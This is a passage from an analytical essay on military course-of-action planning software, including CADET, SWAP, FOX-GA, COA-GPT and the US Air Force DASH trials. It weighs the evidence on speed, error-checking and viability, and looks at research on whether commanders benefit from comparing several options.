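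The first-hand report by Rasch and colleagues describes eight majors and lieutenant colonels with 11 to 23 years of service. On the first day, the officers had four hours of training, much of it on how to avoid crashes and move files between programs. The experimenters then formed two groups of four with similar skills. On the second day, one group planned by hand and the other used ICCES. On the third day, the groups swapped methods and worked on a new scenario. Kott and colleagues later described two teams of eight and did not mention the swap, but the first-hand report is more likely to be right.

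Each group had to produce three COA sketches with statements, and a detailed matrix for the COA it thought best. Rasch and colleagues report that ICCES could shorten the analysis by several hours. Nearly all the saving came after the officers had entered their plan, when CADET produced the detail. Entering the plan might take as long as drawing it by hand, so it matters more that entry time is missing from the blinded comparison. Observers timed the groups, but Rasch and colleagues don't give the figures needed to calculate the net saving.

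They also found that the COAs from both methods led to similar estimates of friendly losses and time to complete the mission. This is weak evidence that the plans were equally good, because no force carried them out and the estimates came from manual wargames or from ICCES, whose loss formula the developers had fitted to officers' expectations. Rasch and colleagues do not claim statistical validity. There were only two groups, and the swap introduced other differences. For example, the group that used ICCES on the third day had last practised with it two days earlier.

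The officers learned ICCES quickly but had trouble reading the synchronization matrices it generated. Rasch and colleagues suggest that an animation of the plan would help. The officers also wanted the sketch to update when they changed an entry in the matrix, which ICCES could not do.

### Agreement or insufficient checking?

The officers using ICCES edited only about 10% to 15% of the matrix entries. Rasch and colleagues take this as a sign that the officers agreed with the overwhelming majority of the plan. That may be right, since the officers were experienced, were free to change anything, and generally did not complain about the quality of the result. Many entries were also routine, such as a march or a resupply, so there was little to disagree with.

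But an officer who doesn't check an entry also leaves it unchanged. These officers had difficulty understanding the matrix, so they may have missed errors in it. The retired officer in the blinded comparison edited even less, and in 20 minutes he could have spent only four seconds on each entry of a 300-entry matrix. The judges gave the edited plans an average of 4.2, below the mark for typical work. Evidently they saw weaknesses that his edits had not removed, although some may have come from the original concept.

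CADET's users also checked less as they gained experience. The program can stop after every ten or so new tasks to let the user inspect and change them. Kott and colleagues observed that users typically did this only a few times, and once they were confident in the program, they had it complete the whole plan without stopping. Their confidence may have been justified, but nobody measured whether they could still spot a bad plan.

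An experiment with planted errors could separate the two explanations. Suppose the experimenters make 20 of a matrix's 200 entries wrong. One officer changes 24 entries, including 18 of the wrong ones. Another also changes 24, but only three of those were wrong and the rest were matters of taste. Both have edited 12% of the matrix, but the first has checked it well, while the second has left 17 errors in the plan.

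Some of the errors should be visible in a single cell, such as artillery firing at a target beyond its range. Others should appear only when the officer compares cells, such as two battalions using the bridge at once. CADET should not highlight any of them, because an officer who checks only the highlighted conflicts is taking the lack of a highlight as proof that everything else is sound, which would be automation bias.

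The experimenters should also give officers handmade matrices with the same errors. People overlook mistakes in their colleagues' work too, so if officers missed many of the errors in CADET's plans, that alone would not show that the software had made them less careful.

### Originality and predictability

Some planners whom CADET's developers interviewed thought that any plan made with a computer would be simplistic and easy for the enemy to predict. Rasch and colleagues answer that ICCES let officers draw whatever course of action they wanted, so it did not restrict their tactics. They report no evidence that the plans were less imaginative.

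Their argument is convincing for the main idea of a plan. CADET doesn't steer the officer towards the northern or the southern crossing, since it has no COA to suggest. But the officer has to express the idea using tasks the program has procedures for. Users who aren't programmers can add new types of task with a point-and-click tool, though the developers acknowledge that the tool can't handle every type. An officer with an unusual idea and four hours to plan might settle for the nearest standard task.

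Supporting detail is more likely to become predictable when software fills it in. CADET has one procedure for each type of task, so two officers who enter the same concept and data will get the same supporting tasks before editing. An enemy who knew the procedures could guess when the artillery would move or where the fuel trucks would stop. Human staffs also follow doctrine, so their details may be predictable too, but different staffs make different choices and mistakes. It would take an experiment to find out which plans are easier to predict. For example, officers playing the enemy could study the situation and forecast the brigade's actions without knowing how its staff had made the plan.

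ICCES did not include such a test, and Rasch and colleagues do not describe any independent grading of originality. Finding "no evidence" of harm with only eight officers is therefore only mildly reassuring.

Rasch and colleagues also suggest that faster analysis could encourage originality, because a staff would have time to try unconventional COAs. This is plausible, since an officer could run the southern crossing through CADET and then try sending the main force across in the north at night. But the experiment could not show whether officers with ICCES would choose to explore more, because both groups had to produce three COAs and only one matrix. CADET's rules and loss estimates also come from doctrine and from what experienced officers expect, so they may be least reliable for unconventional plans.

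### The Norwegian trial

A larger trial in Norway gave planners a simulation for comparing their COAs. *Cloud-based decision support system for planning military operations* (Seehuus, Rise and colleagues, 2020) describes SWAP (Simulation-supported Wargaming for Analysis of Plans), a prototype from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The user draws a COA on a digital map, and SWAP suggests routes and good observation points. It can then simulate the COA against an enemy plan and show movements, losses and supplies. SWAP fills in less of the plan than CADET does, because the user assigns the main tasks and coordinates them.

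In February 2019, 52 final-year cadets from the Norwegian Military Academy tried SWAP in 17 groups, 16 of three and one of four. Every group planned one battalion operation with SWAP and another with a paper map. Nine groups started with paper and eight with SWAP. Each group had two hours per operation and had to brief one recommended COA and several alternatives. After each session, every cadet filled in a questionnaire.

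The cadets had only 30 minutes on the day to get used to SWAP, but they could use all its functions fairly easily, and their feedback was generally positive. They asked for standard military symbols, a clearer display of who does what and when, and a synchronization matrix. The last request suggests that planners still liked the matrix format, even though officers had trouble with CADET's large matrices.

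The simulation was too slow for its main purpose. It ran at about seven times real time, so a full two-hour session could cover only 14 hours of fighting. The cadets did not have time to simulate several COAs and finish their briefing.

The simulation also left out or simplified important parts of the battle. According to the cadets' manual, artillery had no effect, units could drive straight through minefields, and engineers clearing an obstacle waited for an hour. One group nevertheless reported in its briefing that a COA would cause the highest losses among engineers, "based on simulation", and recommended keeping them behind another unit until they reached the minefields. The advice may have been sensible, but the simulation was poor evidence for it.

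The trial had 17 groups instead of two, so it could have compared the two methods more reliably than the ICCES experiment did. But the researchers told the cadets that feedback on SWAP mattered more than a good briefing, and they acknowledge that this makes comparing the results somewhat unfair. Seehuus and colleagues had also planned to test several hypotheses about analytical and intuitive decision-making, but their 2020 account contains only user feedback. In *Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning*, Seehuus, Rise and colleagues (2019) also left those tests for later.

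Bråthen (2022), in *Krigsspill i operasjonsplanlegging* (wargaming in operational planning), reports that the cadets could explore courses of action and produce a briefing "fast" after a short introduction. This supports the claim that SWAP is easy to learn, but it does not show that SWAP is faster than paper, because the cadets had two hours with each.

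## How does software generate options, and how many of them would work?

CADET and SWAP start from a plan drawn by a person, while option-presentation software proposes plans itself. *FOX-GA* (Hayes and Schlabach, 1998) describes a program that uses a genetic algorithm to generate brigade plans and tests them in a simple wargame. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the best positions for a battalion's platoons. In *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a language model writes the plan. DARPA wanted Deep Green, the programme for which Adapx developed STP, to explore how each of the commander's own options might turn out.

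| Approach | What the software searches | What it scores | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search (FOX-GA) | Ways to spread a brigade's units across its routes of attack | Losses and ground gained, averaged over six enemy plans | Acceptable risk, the state of both forces and the type of score; programmers supply the map and the enemy plans |
| Search over starting positions (Schubert and colleagues) | Places for up to 16 platoons to meet an attack | Enemy strength that gets through, then losses on both sides | The forces, the map areas and the enemy's routes |
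| Branching simulation (Deep Green) | Ways the battle could unfold | How likely, valuable and flexible each future is | The options for both sides |
| Language model (COA-GPT) | Nothing systematic; the model writes a plan from a prompt | Nothing until a person has approved the plan | The mission, terrain, list of units and comments on drafts |

### Searching for plans with a high score

In FOX-GA's only scenario, which resembles the river crossing, a mechanised brigade attacks an enemy battalion. The program stores each plan as a string of 36 binary digits, which record ten choices, including which battalions take which route and how the brigade uses its reserve. About 45 billion strings make valid plans. FOX-GA tests 3,000 a minute, so testing them all would take more than 28 years.

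A genetic algorithm reduces the work by combining plans. It starts with random plans, cuts two of them at the same point and swaps the ends. One of the resulting plans might combine the first plan's battalion positions with the second's use of the reserve. The program also occasionally flips a single digit in a plan. It keeps the plans that score well and repeats the process. It usually finds good plans after about 50 generations and its best after 200 to 300.

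FOX-GA scores a plan by simulating battles against six enemy plans on a simplified map, a grid of routes crossed by lines of defensible ground. When opposing units meet, the program calculates losses from their force ratio and uses rules to determine whether each unit advances, holds or falls back. It scores each battle on both sides' remaining strength and the ground won or lost, then averages the six scores.

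A plan can have the highest average score and still fail badly against one enemy plan. Suppose one plan scores 9 out of 10 against five enemy plans and 0 against the sixth, while another scores 7 against all six. The first ranks higher, with an average of 7.5, but a commander who expects the sixth enemy plan would want the second.

Genetic algorithms also tend to fill up with near-copies of one good plan. To prevent this, FOX-GA compares each pair of parents with their two children and keeps the best of the four and the next best that arranges the battalions differently. The developers defined variety this way because officers see plans with the same arrangement as versions of one plan. FOX-GA found plans in only 23 different arrangements, compared with 45 for a simpler search method, but its plans scored higher within any given arrangement. Both methods used the same score, so this comparison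 tests the search and not whether the plans would work. FOX-GA displays 10 to 20 plans, and the officer picks three to five for the staff to develop.

The program by Schubert and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency plans for the defender. Sixteen enemy platoons advance along fixed routes near the Swedish town of Norrtälje, and the map has 14 areas where fighting can occur. Sixteen defending platoons could start in 14¹⁶ arrangements, or about two billion billion. The program first tests 256 arrangements spread across these possibilities, then makes new ones by moving a single platoon or combining two existing arrangements. With ten platoons, it tests about 4,500 arrangements in about seven and a half minutes on twelve processor cores.

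It looks for the arrangement with the lowest value of

E + 0.2 × (own losses) − 0.1 × (enemy losses)

where E is the enemy strength that survives and could break through. Destroying one more unit of enemy strength lowers E by 1 and raises enemy losses by 1, which improves the score by 1.1. Losing one unit of the defender's strength worsens it by only 0.2. The program will therefore sacrifice up to 5.5 units of its own side's strength to destroy one more of the enemy's. That might suit a last line of defence, but not a battalion that has to fight again the next day.

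In this scenario the defender needed at least seven platoons to stop the enemy. With seven, the program sorted its plans into 51 clusters by similarity, and only two clusters contained a winning plan. The program can show the commander the best plan from each cluster. Schubert and colleagues chose this approach because a commander given a single recommendation can only accept or reject it, while a list of the top-scoring plans would contain many that look alike.

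The simulation ignores terrain and weather, and the enemy keeps to its routes however badly the battle goes. A defence that wins in the simulation may fail against an enemy that turns round. Schubert and colleagues also leave open how a commander should work with the program.

### Branching from the commander's options

DARPA gave Deep Green a job other than generating options because it expected officers to resist machine-made plans. It wrote in its call for proposals that leaders in the field "generally do not want machine-generated courses of action" (quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*). DARPA still planned some small projects in which software would vary the options people had drawn.

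Colonel John Surdu, who managed the programme, explained the design in AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*. The commander and staff would sketch options for their own side and others, and a component named Blitzkrieg would simulate them. The simulation would branch into different kinds of outcome, such as one side collapsing quickly, one side withdrawing and leaving the other to decide whether to pursue, or both pulling back with heavy losses. Blitzkrieg would estimate how likely each outcome was and continue simulating from there. Ordinary combat models instead run the same battle many times and give a range of casualty figures.

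The number of possible futures grows quickly. Three options for each side make nine pairings. If each pairing can lead to three outcomes at first contact, and each of those to three more at the second, there are 81 possible futures.

A second component, Crystal Ball, would use reports from the real battle to update the likelihood of each future. It would drop futures that had become very unlikely and prompt the commander for new options when a bad future was becoming more likely.

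*Deep Green Seedling* (Goldman, Nelson and colleagues, 2007) works through an example in which a Marine battalion defends a river with three bridges. The commander considers either holding the river line or letting the enemy start to cross and then striking its flank. The staff suggest enemy plans, and the software builds a graph of possible futures. The graph branches on whether the fog lifts and whether the enemy has spotted a reconnaissance company that believes it is hidden. The commander then looks for the points where good and bad futures separate. If the flank attack fails mainly when the enemy has spotted the company, the staff know to find out first whether it has been seen.

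DARPA wanted Deep Green to analyse three options for each side within 30 minutes by the end of the first phase, and within three minutes by the end of the third. It set these targets before development began, so they don't show what the software achieved.

### Plans from a language model

COA-GPT uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write plans without search or simulation. Goecks and Waytowich, at the US Army Research Laboratory, give the model short extracts from doctrine, a description of the mission and terrain, and a list of every unit with its position. Within seconds, it returns a named plan, a summary and one command for each friendly unit. The user can ask for changes in ordinary language. COA-GPT simulates the plan only after the user approves it.

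They tested it in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the enemy and take an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that was destroyed or retreated over a bridge.

Without human comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than reinforcement-learning programs trained on the scenario, one of them over 112,000 simulated battles. With comments, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is because it gave each unit one command at the start, while the expert and the learning programs could react throughout the battle. Because the expert's score also reflected decisions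 made during the battle, COA-GPT's score is more impressive as a test of planning.

However, the comments may explain much of the final score. Goecks and Waytowich gave the same two comments on every draft. One was to attack the enemy's aircraft with both aircraft units. The other was to send the scouts alone to one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups, each aimed at an enemy artillery unit. Together these comments come close to a full plan, so the best version tests how well a language model carries out a person's idea.

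The sample was also smaller than it seems. Goecks and Waytowich ran 50 battles for each version, but these were five plans run ten times each, and repeating a plan adds little information because StarCraft II is mostly deterministic. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4 Turbo, and a current one might score higher. But the enemy in this game mainly held fixed positions, so a higher score would still not show that the model's plans could beat an enemy who adapts.

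### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested option generators with serving personnel in its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) series. The trials cover air operations and involve shorter decisions than a brigade's plan, but they provide the best-known figures on how many machine-generated options would work. The Air Force grades options as "viable" and "tactically valid", but does not appear to have published the exact criteria.

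DASH-1 took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, US and Canadian personnel spent two weeks with company and Air Force programmers, who built prototype tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

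DASH-2 followed in July 2025, with teams from six companies and one from the Air Force. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the trial and described the task in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control post, had to choose the best available weapon system for each target. They could draw on Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber capabilities as well as aircraft. The software gave them a ranked list, often with reasons. The Air Force compared crews with and without the software on speed, number of options and quality.

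Officials and reporters then published several speed figures that seem to conflict.

| Published figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| About 400 times faster | Options per second: 10 in 8 seconds against 3 in 16 minutes |
| 10 seconds against 16 minutes | The wait for options, which is 96 times shorter |
| 30 times more options | The number of options, regardless of time |
| 16 times faster | The speed of recommendations, with no published calculation |

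Breaking Defense calculated the figure of 400 from numbers given by Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who worked on the trials. The software produced ten options in eight seconds, and the human staff produced three in 16 minutes. That makes the software 400 times faster per option, but someone waiting for a first set of options would notice the 120-fold difference between eight seconds and 16 minutes.

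Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the time as 10 seconds instead of eight, which is only a difference in rounding or in the tool measured. The 30-fold increase can't come from Claude's example, since ten options are only 3.3 times as many as three. It probably covers output over a longer session. The 16-fold figure came from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials. It would cut 16 minutes to one, so it may be an average that includes slower tools, or it may cover other steps. None of these figures clearly includes the time a person needs to check the options and choose one.

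*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, written by Henley for the Air Force, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. One company's tool produced valid recommendations about 70% of the time. Officials projected that changing one algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave an example of a failure in which the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, when the sensor might not detect its target. Such an option can look sound on a list because the aircraft is available, the weapon is in range and the target is correct. Claude said that two weeks was too little time for the programmers to build in the necessary checks.

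### Does 97% against 48% show that machines plan better?

In September 2025, DASH-3 moved from choosing weapons to planning sequences of actions. Six company teams and one Air Force team worked with US, Canadian and British personnel. They worked on problems that included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electronic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

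Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software generated courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's recommendations were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's options.

The comparison is between the best tool and typical human performance. The Air Force has not published the other tools' results or the best human crew's. Picking the winner after seeing the results also inflates its score. If seven tools each produced valid options 85% of the time and judges graded 30 options from each, the best score would average about 93% by luck alone. Such luck can't explain a 49-point gap, but it means 97% probably overstates how well the same tool would do next time.

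The problems also put people at a disadvantage, as Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took participants outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most had experience of air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The participants used unclassified approximations of their usual systems and data.

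People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of weapon performance. The human crews often forgot or misremembered details. The company behind the 97% tool had reorganised the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 19-minute comparison leaves out this skilled human work. A fairer test would give the human crews the same reorganised tables, perhaps with a search function. If their figure then rose sharply from 48%, much of the machine's advantage would have come from access to data rather than better planning.

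The Air Force also has not published how many plans the percentages are based on, who graded them, or whether the graders knew which were machine-made. If the crews produced 25 plans, for example, 48% would mean 12 good ones, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 68%, still well below 97%. The trial is therefore some evidence that a well-prepared tool can outperform people on unfamiliar problems under stress, but little evidence about experienced staffs doing familiar work.

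Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs the AI had invented. That does not rule out faults like the infrared weapon in cloud, which was a real weapon but unsuited to the conditions. The DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, and staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand, so we can't tell from the 97% whether the tools could account for cloud.

A viable option may still need much work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, told the Air Force that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. His team counts 13 steps in producing an executable plan, and generating COAs is one of them.

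The Air Force does not seem to have released a technical report on DASH-3, so all the main figures come from the organisation that sponsored it. It also does not seem to have published comparable viability rates for the trials it has run since. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week event that combined tools from the earlier trials. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force observed faster decisions there. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), published in September, covers another DASH that followed. The Air Force presents that trial mainly as a test of how to buy and deliver software quickly.

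### The work of checking 300 options

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Of those 300, 90 would be invalid if 70% were valid, and nine if 97% were valid. The 97% rate comes from a different task, in DASH-3.

If a battle manager needs 30 seconds to check one option, checking all 300 would take two and a half hours. With 20 problems in an hour, she has three minutes for each, enough to check six options. A human crew that produced three options at the same error rate would produce about one bad option, and she could check all three in 90 seconds. Software that is as accurate as people can therefore leave her far more errors to find, because it generates far more options.

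In practice, she will look at the top of the ranked list, so the risk depends on how often a bad option ranks first. The Air Force has not published that figure. If the ranking were no better than chance at separating good options from bad, and she accepted the top option each time without checking, the results would be as follows.

| Share of options that are valid | Bad options among 300 | Bad choices expected in 20 problems | Chance that all 20 choices are good |
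|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 97% | 9 | 0.6 | 54% |

A useful ranking would improve these odds. But the same software generates and ranks the options, so both steps may share a fault. If the program doesn't account for cloud when it generates options, it may not do so when it ranks them either, and it could put the infrared weapon first.

Shared faults can also make checking easier. If all 40 infrared options fail because of cloud, an officer who notices the problem once can remove all 40, provided the display lets her sort by sensor. A programmer can also add a rule to the software that excludes infrared options when cloud would block them. The remaining errors will tend to be ones nobody has thought of, which may be harder to spot.

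Developers can also show fewer options, as Hayes and Schlabach do. At 30 seconds each, an officer could check FOX-GA's 10 to 20 plans in five to ten minutes. But she never sees the thousands of other plans that the software discards based on their scores. If the score doesn't account for soft ground, as the one used by Schubert and colleagues would not, all the plans on a short list may send tanks across it. The software may have discarded a plan that uses the firm road because it scored slightly lower.

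For the same reason, 300 options do not necessarily give a commander 300 real choices. Many may differ only in which of two identical aircraft carries the weapon. FOX-GA's rule about battalion arrangements was meant to solve this problem, but the published DASH figures count options without measuring how much they differ. Even a larger set of distinct options may not lead an experienced commander to a better decision.

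### What a viable option can leave out

An option can be viable and still be illegal, dangerously escalatory or contrary to what the commander wants. Ohlund said the DASH-3 tools took into account risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. "Risk" might include risk to civilians, which DefenseScoop lists among the factors that battle managers consider. But the grading criteria have not been published, so nobody outside the trial can tell whether an option that endangered a hospital would have failed.

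The public scoring rules for COA-GPT's game have no term for civilians. Two plans that destroy the same enemy units with the same losses score equally, even if one would send tanks through a crowded town in a real operation. A language model might avoid the town anyway, but no one could tell from the score whether it did.

Some options also need permission from someone else. In the river scenario by Goldman and colleagues, the Marine battalion could blow up the bridges only if a higher commander agreed. A program that checks for engineers, explosives and enough time would classify demolition as viable even without that approval. Surdu pointed out that destroying a bridge also stops supplies from crossing and residents from getting to work. Edwards notes in the account of the combined trial that air battle managers similarly prepare information for space and cyber operations but have no authority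 to carry them out.

Escalation is harder to score because it depends on how another government will react. If the guns covering the southern crossing stood just across an international border, the brigade's artillery might be able to destroy them in minutes. Firing on them would pass every test of range, ammunition and time, but it could bring another country into the war.

Software can fit its options to the commander's intent, but only to the part of the intent that its inputs and score can express. Ohlund said that the DASH-2 tools could rank their options by intent, and the Air Force defines DASH-3 plans as ones that should match it. FOX-GA's two types of score measure ground and surviving strength, so a plan that took the hill with few losses but lost the bridge that the second brigade needs could still rank first.

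## Does choosing among several options help an experienced commander?

US Army doctrine assumes that a commander decides better after comparing several distinct courses of action. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, argues that experienced people usually recognise one workable option and should test and improve it. Experiments with officers give little support for building several complete plans before choosing. But in most of these experiments the officers had to invent the options themselves, so the results apply only partly to software that supplies the options.

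### Comparing options or recognising one

The doctrinal method belongs to a tradition that Lussier (1992), in *Early Decisions and Concurrent Option Comparison in Problem Solving Groups*, calls decision analytic. People list the options, estimate how each might turn out, score the results and choose the option with the highest total. If they carry out every step accurately, the method can often guarantee the best option. Lussier, who worked for the US Army Research Institute, says that the method may take too long and that people may get the steps wrong.

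Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, sets out the alternative, the recognition-primed decision model. Suppose the brigade commander at the river has planned crossings before. She sees that the enemy is watching the obvious site and recognises the situation as familiar. A familiar solution comes to mind, a diversion in the north and a crossing in the south. She then imagines carrying it out. If she pictures the tanks sinking into the soft southern bank, she adds engineers to lay a track. If she can't repair the plan, she drops it and tries the next one that comes to mind. She accepts the first plan that is good enough and never compares two plans.

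Klein's field studies covered firefighting commanders and nurses looking after very premature infants. Both have to act while the situation gets worse, and Klein claims that people in such situations don't generate and compare options, even hastily. Field studies like these show how experts decide, but they can't show that comparing options would have led to worse decisions.

Chess allows a cleaner test because strong players can grade every move. Klein and three colleagues found in 1995 that skilled players usually thought of a good move first. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab later found that when skilled people dropped their first idea for a later one, the later one was significantly worse. Weaker players have less reason to trust their first idea. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) reports that they were more vulnerable in short-term tactical positions than in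 long-term strategic ones, especially under time pressure. A chess player can see the whole board, while a brigade commander may not know where the enemy's reserve is.

A senior officer may still lack relevant experience. *The 7-Step Model*, a defence of the Army's deliberate process, points out that promotion puts officers in unfamiliar positions and that future enemies may use unfamiliar tactics. It still recommends that the Army also adopt a planning method based on recognition.

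### What happened when officers chose early

Lussier tested option comparison on 73 groups of US Army captains at a staff school. Each group of 11 had about five hours to plan how to buy, place and staff a new training device within a fixed budget, and the exercise gave each solution a numerical score. Lussier randomly assigned the groups to four conditions. In three of them, one member had orders to make the group propose and compare at least two courses of action (COAs), with varying amounts of guidance. In a later experiment, another 33 groups had to choose a COA early.

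| Instructions | Groups | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 345 |
| Compare COAs | 16 | 296 |
| Compare COAs, with advice on the process | 19 | 320 |
| Compare COAs, with advice on the process and the problem | 19 | 275 |
| Choose early (later experiment) | 33 | 434 |

The school had taught all the captains to compare options, but only one of the 19 uninstructed groups considered more than one COA at a time, compared with about half of the instructed groups. The differences between the first four averages were not statistically significant, and scores varied so much that the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm from comparing.

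Among the instructed groups, those that compared COAs averaged 324 and those that didn't averaged 263. Comparison may not explain this difference, since Lussier suggests that the weakest groups failed both to follow the instructions and to solve the problem. The uninstructed groups hardly ever compared COAs, and they averaged 345.

The groups that had to choose early got 90 minutes to sketch three courses of action and recommend one. They then had two hours to develop it and about half an hour to look for errors. In the earlier experiment, groups that compared courses of action took an average of four hours to choose one. In that experiment, 16% of the groups produced a plan that achieved no training at all, while none of the groups that had to choose early did.

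Lussier did not randomly assign groups between the two experiments. The early choosers also had a fixed schedule and time set aside for finding errors, which may explain part of their success. They averaged 89 points more than the best condition in the earlier experiment, but with this many groups the true difference could be from almost nothing to about 175 points. The captains had no special knowledge of buying training devices, so the experiment tested early commitment rather than expert recognition.

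Swedish experiments compared planning methods on military problems. *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (A step towards a prescriptive model for military tactical decision-making; Thunholm, 2000) describes the planning method that the Swedish Army then taught its officers. Officers prepared at least two enemy options and three fairly detailed options of their own, each covering the whole battle, and scored their own options against a list of factors. Thunholm, an officer and psychologist, objected that this took too long and thought that three prepared options could not capture a battle in which each side keeps reacting to the other.

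He designed a replacement called Planning Under Time-pressure (PUT). Planners define the goal, sketch rough concepts, and then develop and wargame a single plan. *The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarises two experiments that compared PUT with the older method. Officers decided significantly faster with PUT, and in one study of division-level groups the gain in tempo was about 20%. On average, their decisions were equally good with both methods in one experiment and better with PUT in the other.

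Thunholm was testing his own method. His summary gives no sample sizes, so his first experiment, which found no difference in quality, may be as inconclusive as CADET's. Sweden has adopted PUT, but Wallin notes in *Rethinking military planning* that officers mainly use it at lower tactical levels.

Thunholm also reports that 90% of participants committed to a COA before the method called for a decision. If that is typical, officers often begin a formal comparison after they have already chosen. The comparison might still expose a flaw in their preferred COA, or they might only use it to justify their choice.

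In the United States, Klein and John Schmitt, a retired Marine captain, turned the recognition model into a procedure, the Recognition Planning Model. The commander names a preferred COA at the start, and the staff detail, test and wargame it. They compare it with another COA only if they find one that seems significantly better. In 2003, the Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory tried this procedure for two weeks with an improvised brigade staff of retired and serving officers. The officers estimated that it took at least 30% less time than the MDMP, but felt they tended to rush mission analysis to get to the COA.

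The trial had no comparison group, its designers helped report it, and the participants estimated the time saving themselves. The trial shows that officers could use the procedure and liked it, but does not show that it improved their plans.

The staff particularly valued the premortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and explain why. It exposes a single plan to some of the criticism that comparison with other plans would provide. In experiments reported in *Improving Planning*, teams that used a premortem made fewer of the errors that the researchers call fouls, and spent no more time planning. In a second experiment, with 72 people from universities working on an engineering task, the premortem produced about as many reasons and solutions as asking people to imagine the worst case. So any deliberate search for ways a plan could fail may have the same benefit.

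The staff in the 2003 trial asked for better views of the battlefield and a quick way to sketch the commander's COA and send it out. They never asked for software to generate or evaluate COAs. This supports sketch-based planning, although the staff had just learned a single-plan method and so had little reason to ask for more plans.

Both PUT and Lussier's early-choice method allow several rough ideas but avoid developing each one fully before choosing. This saves less effort when software develops the plans, because it can develop three almost as easily as one. Lussier observed that the same captains who avoided comparing COAs in the budgeting exercise readily compared options when the task was to choose one of six armoured vehicles. The vehicles were ready-made options, so the captains mostly had to judge them. A commander who receives finished plans from software is in a similar position,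 but she must first understand each plan, which is harder than understanding a vehicle's specifications.

### A naval display built around recognition

The US Navy used Klein's ideas to design a display. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the prototype that the programme produced for a ship's captain and the officer who directs the fighting under the captain.

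An earlier analysis by Kaempf and colleagues found that 87% of the information exchanges used to assess a situation involved matching events to past experience, and another 12% involved building a story to explain the events. When these officers chose an action, they recognised a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement 94% of the time.

The prototype therefore helps officers see what is happening and recall prepared responses. One panel plots an aircraft's height and distance over time, alongside the range of its weapons and the ship's. Another shows these responses and when to use each. A third lists the assumptions behind the current assessment of the aircraft and the evidence for and against it.

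The third panel addresses a weakness of recognition. A commander who quickly matches a situation to past experience can be wrong, and may then stop looking for other explanations. In tests with existing equipment, some teams kept their first assessment of a threat throughout the scenario despite new information.

Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of the prototype. Each team played two scenarios with it and two with only their normal displays, for a total of 32 runs. With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the important aircraft and ships in the early and middle parts of a scenario. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

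The researchers could not separate the effects of the individual panels, and any clearer display might have produced some of the gain. Air defence also has prepared responses for most situations, while the brigade has none for this river. The experiment is evidence for giving commanders a better view of the situation, but it did not include a list of competing plans, so it does not show whether they should also see several options.

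### What a single score hides

The staff school that Lussier studied taught captains to compare options with weighted criteria. The captains scored each option on each criterion, multiplied each score by that criterion's weight, and added up the results. In the table below, an invented staff gives scores out of 10 to three plans for the river crossing. The weights are for speed, losses avoided and flexibility, in that order.

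| Plan | Speed | Losses avoided | Flexibility | Total with 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cross in the north under smoke | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| B: cross in the south behind a northern diversion | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| C: hold back the bridge until the enemy's reserve moves | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.1 | 6.2 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.7 and narrowly beats B. If the commander moves 0.1 of the weight from speed to avoiding losses, B wins by 0.6. Moving only 0.02 is enough to put B ahead. C would win if she gave 0.5 to flexibility, 0.3 to avoiding losses and 0.2 to speed.

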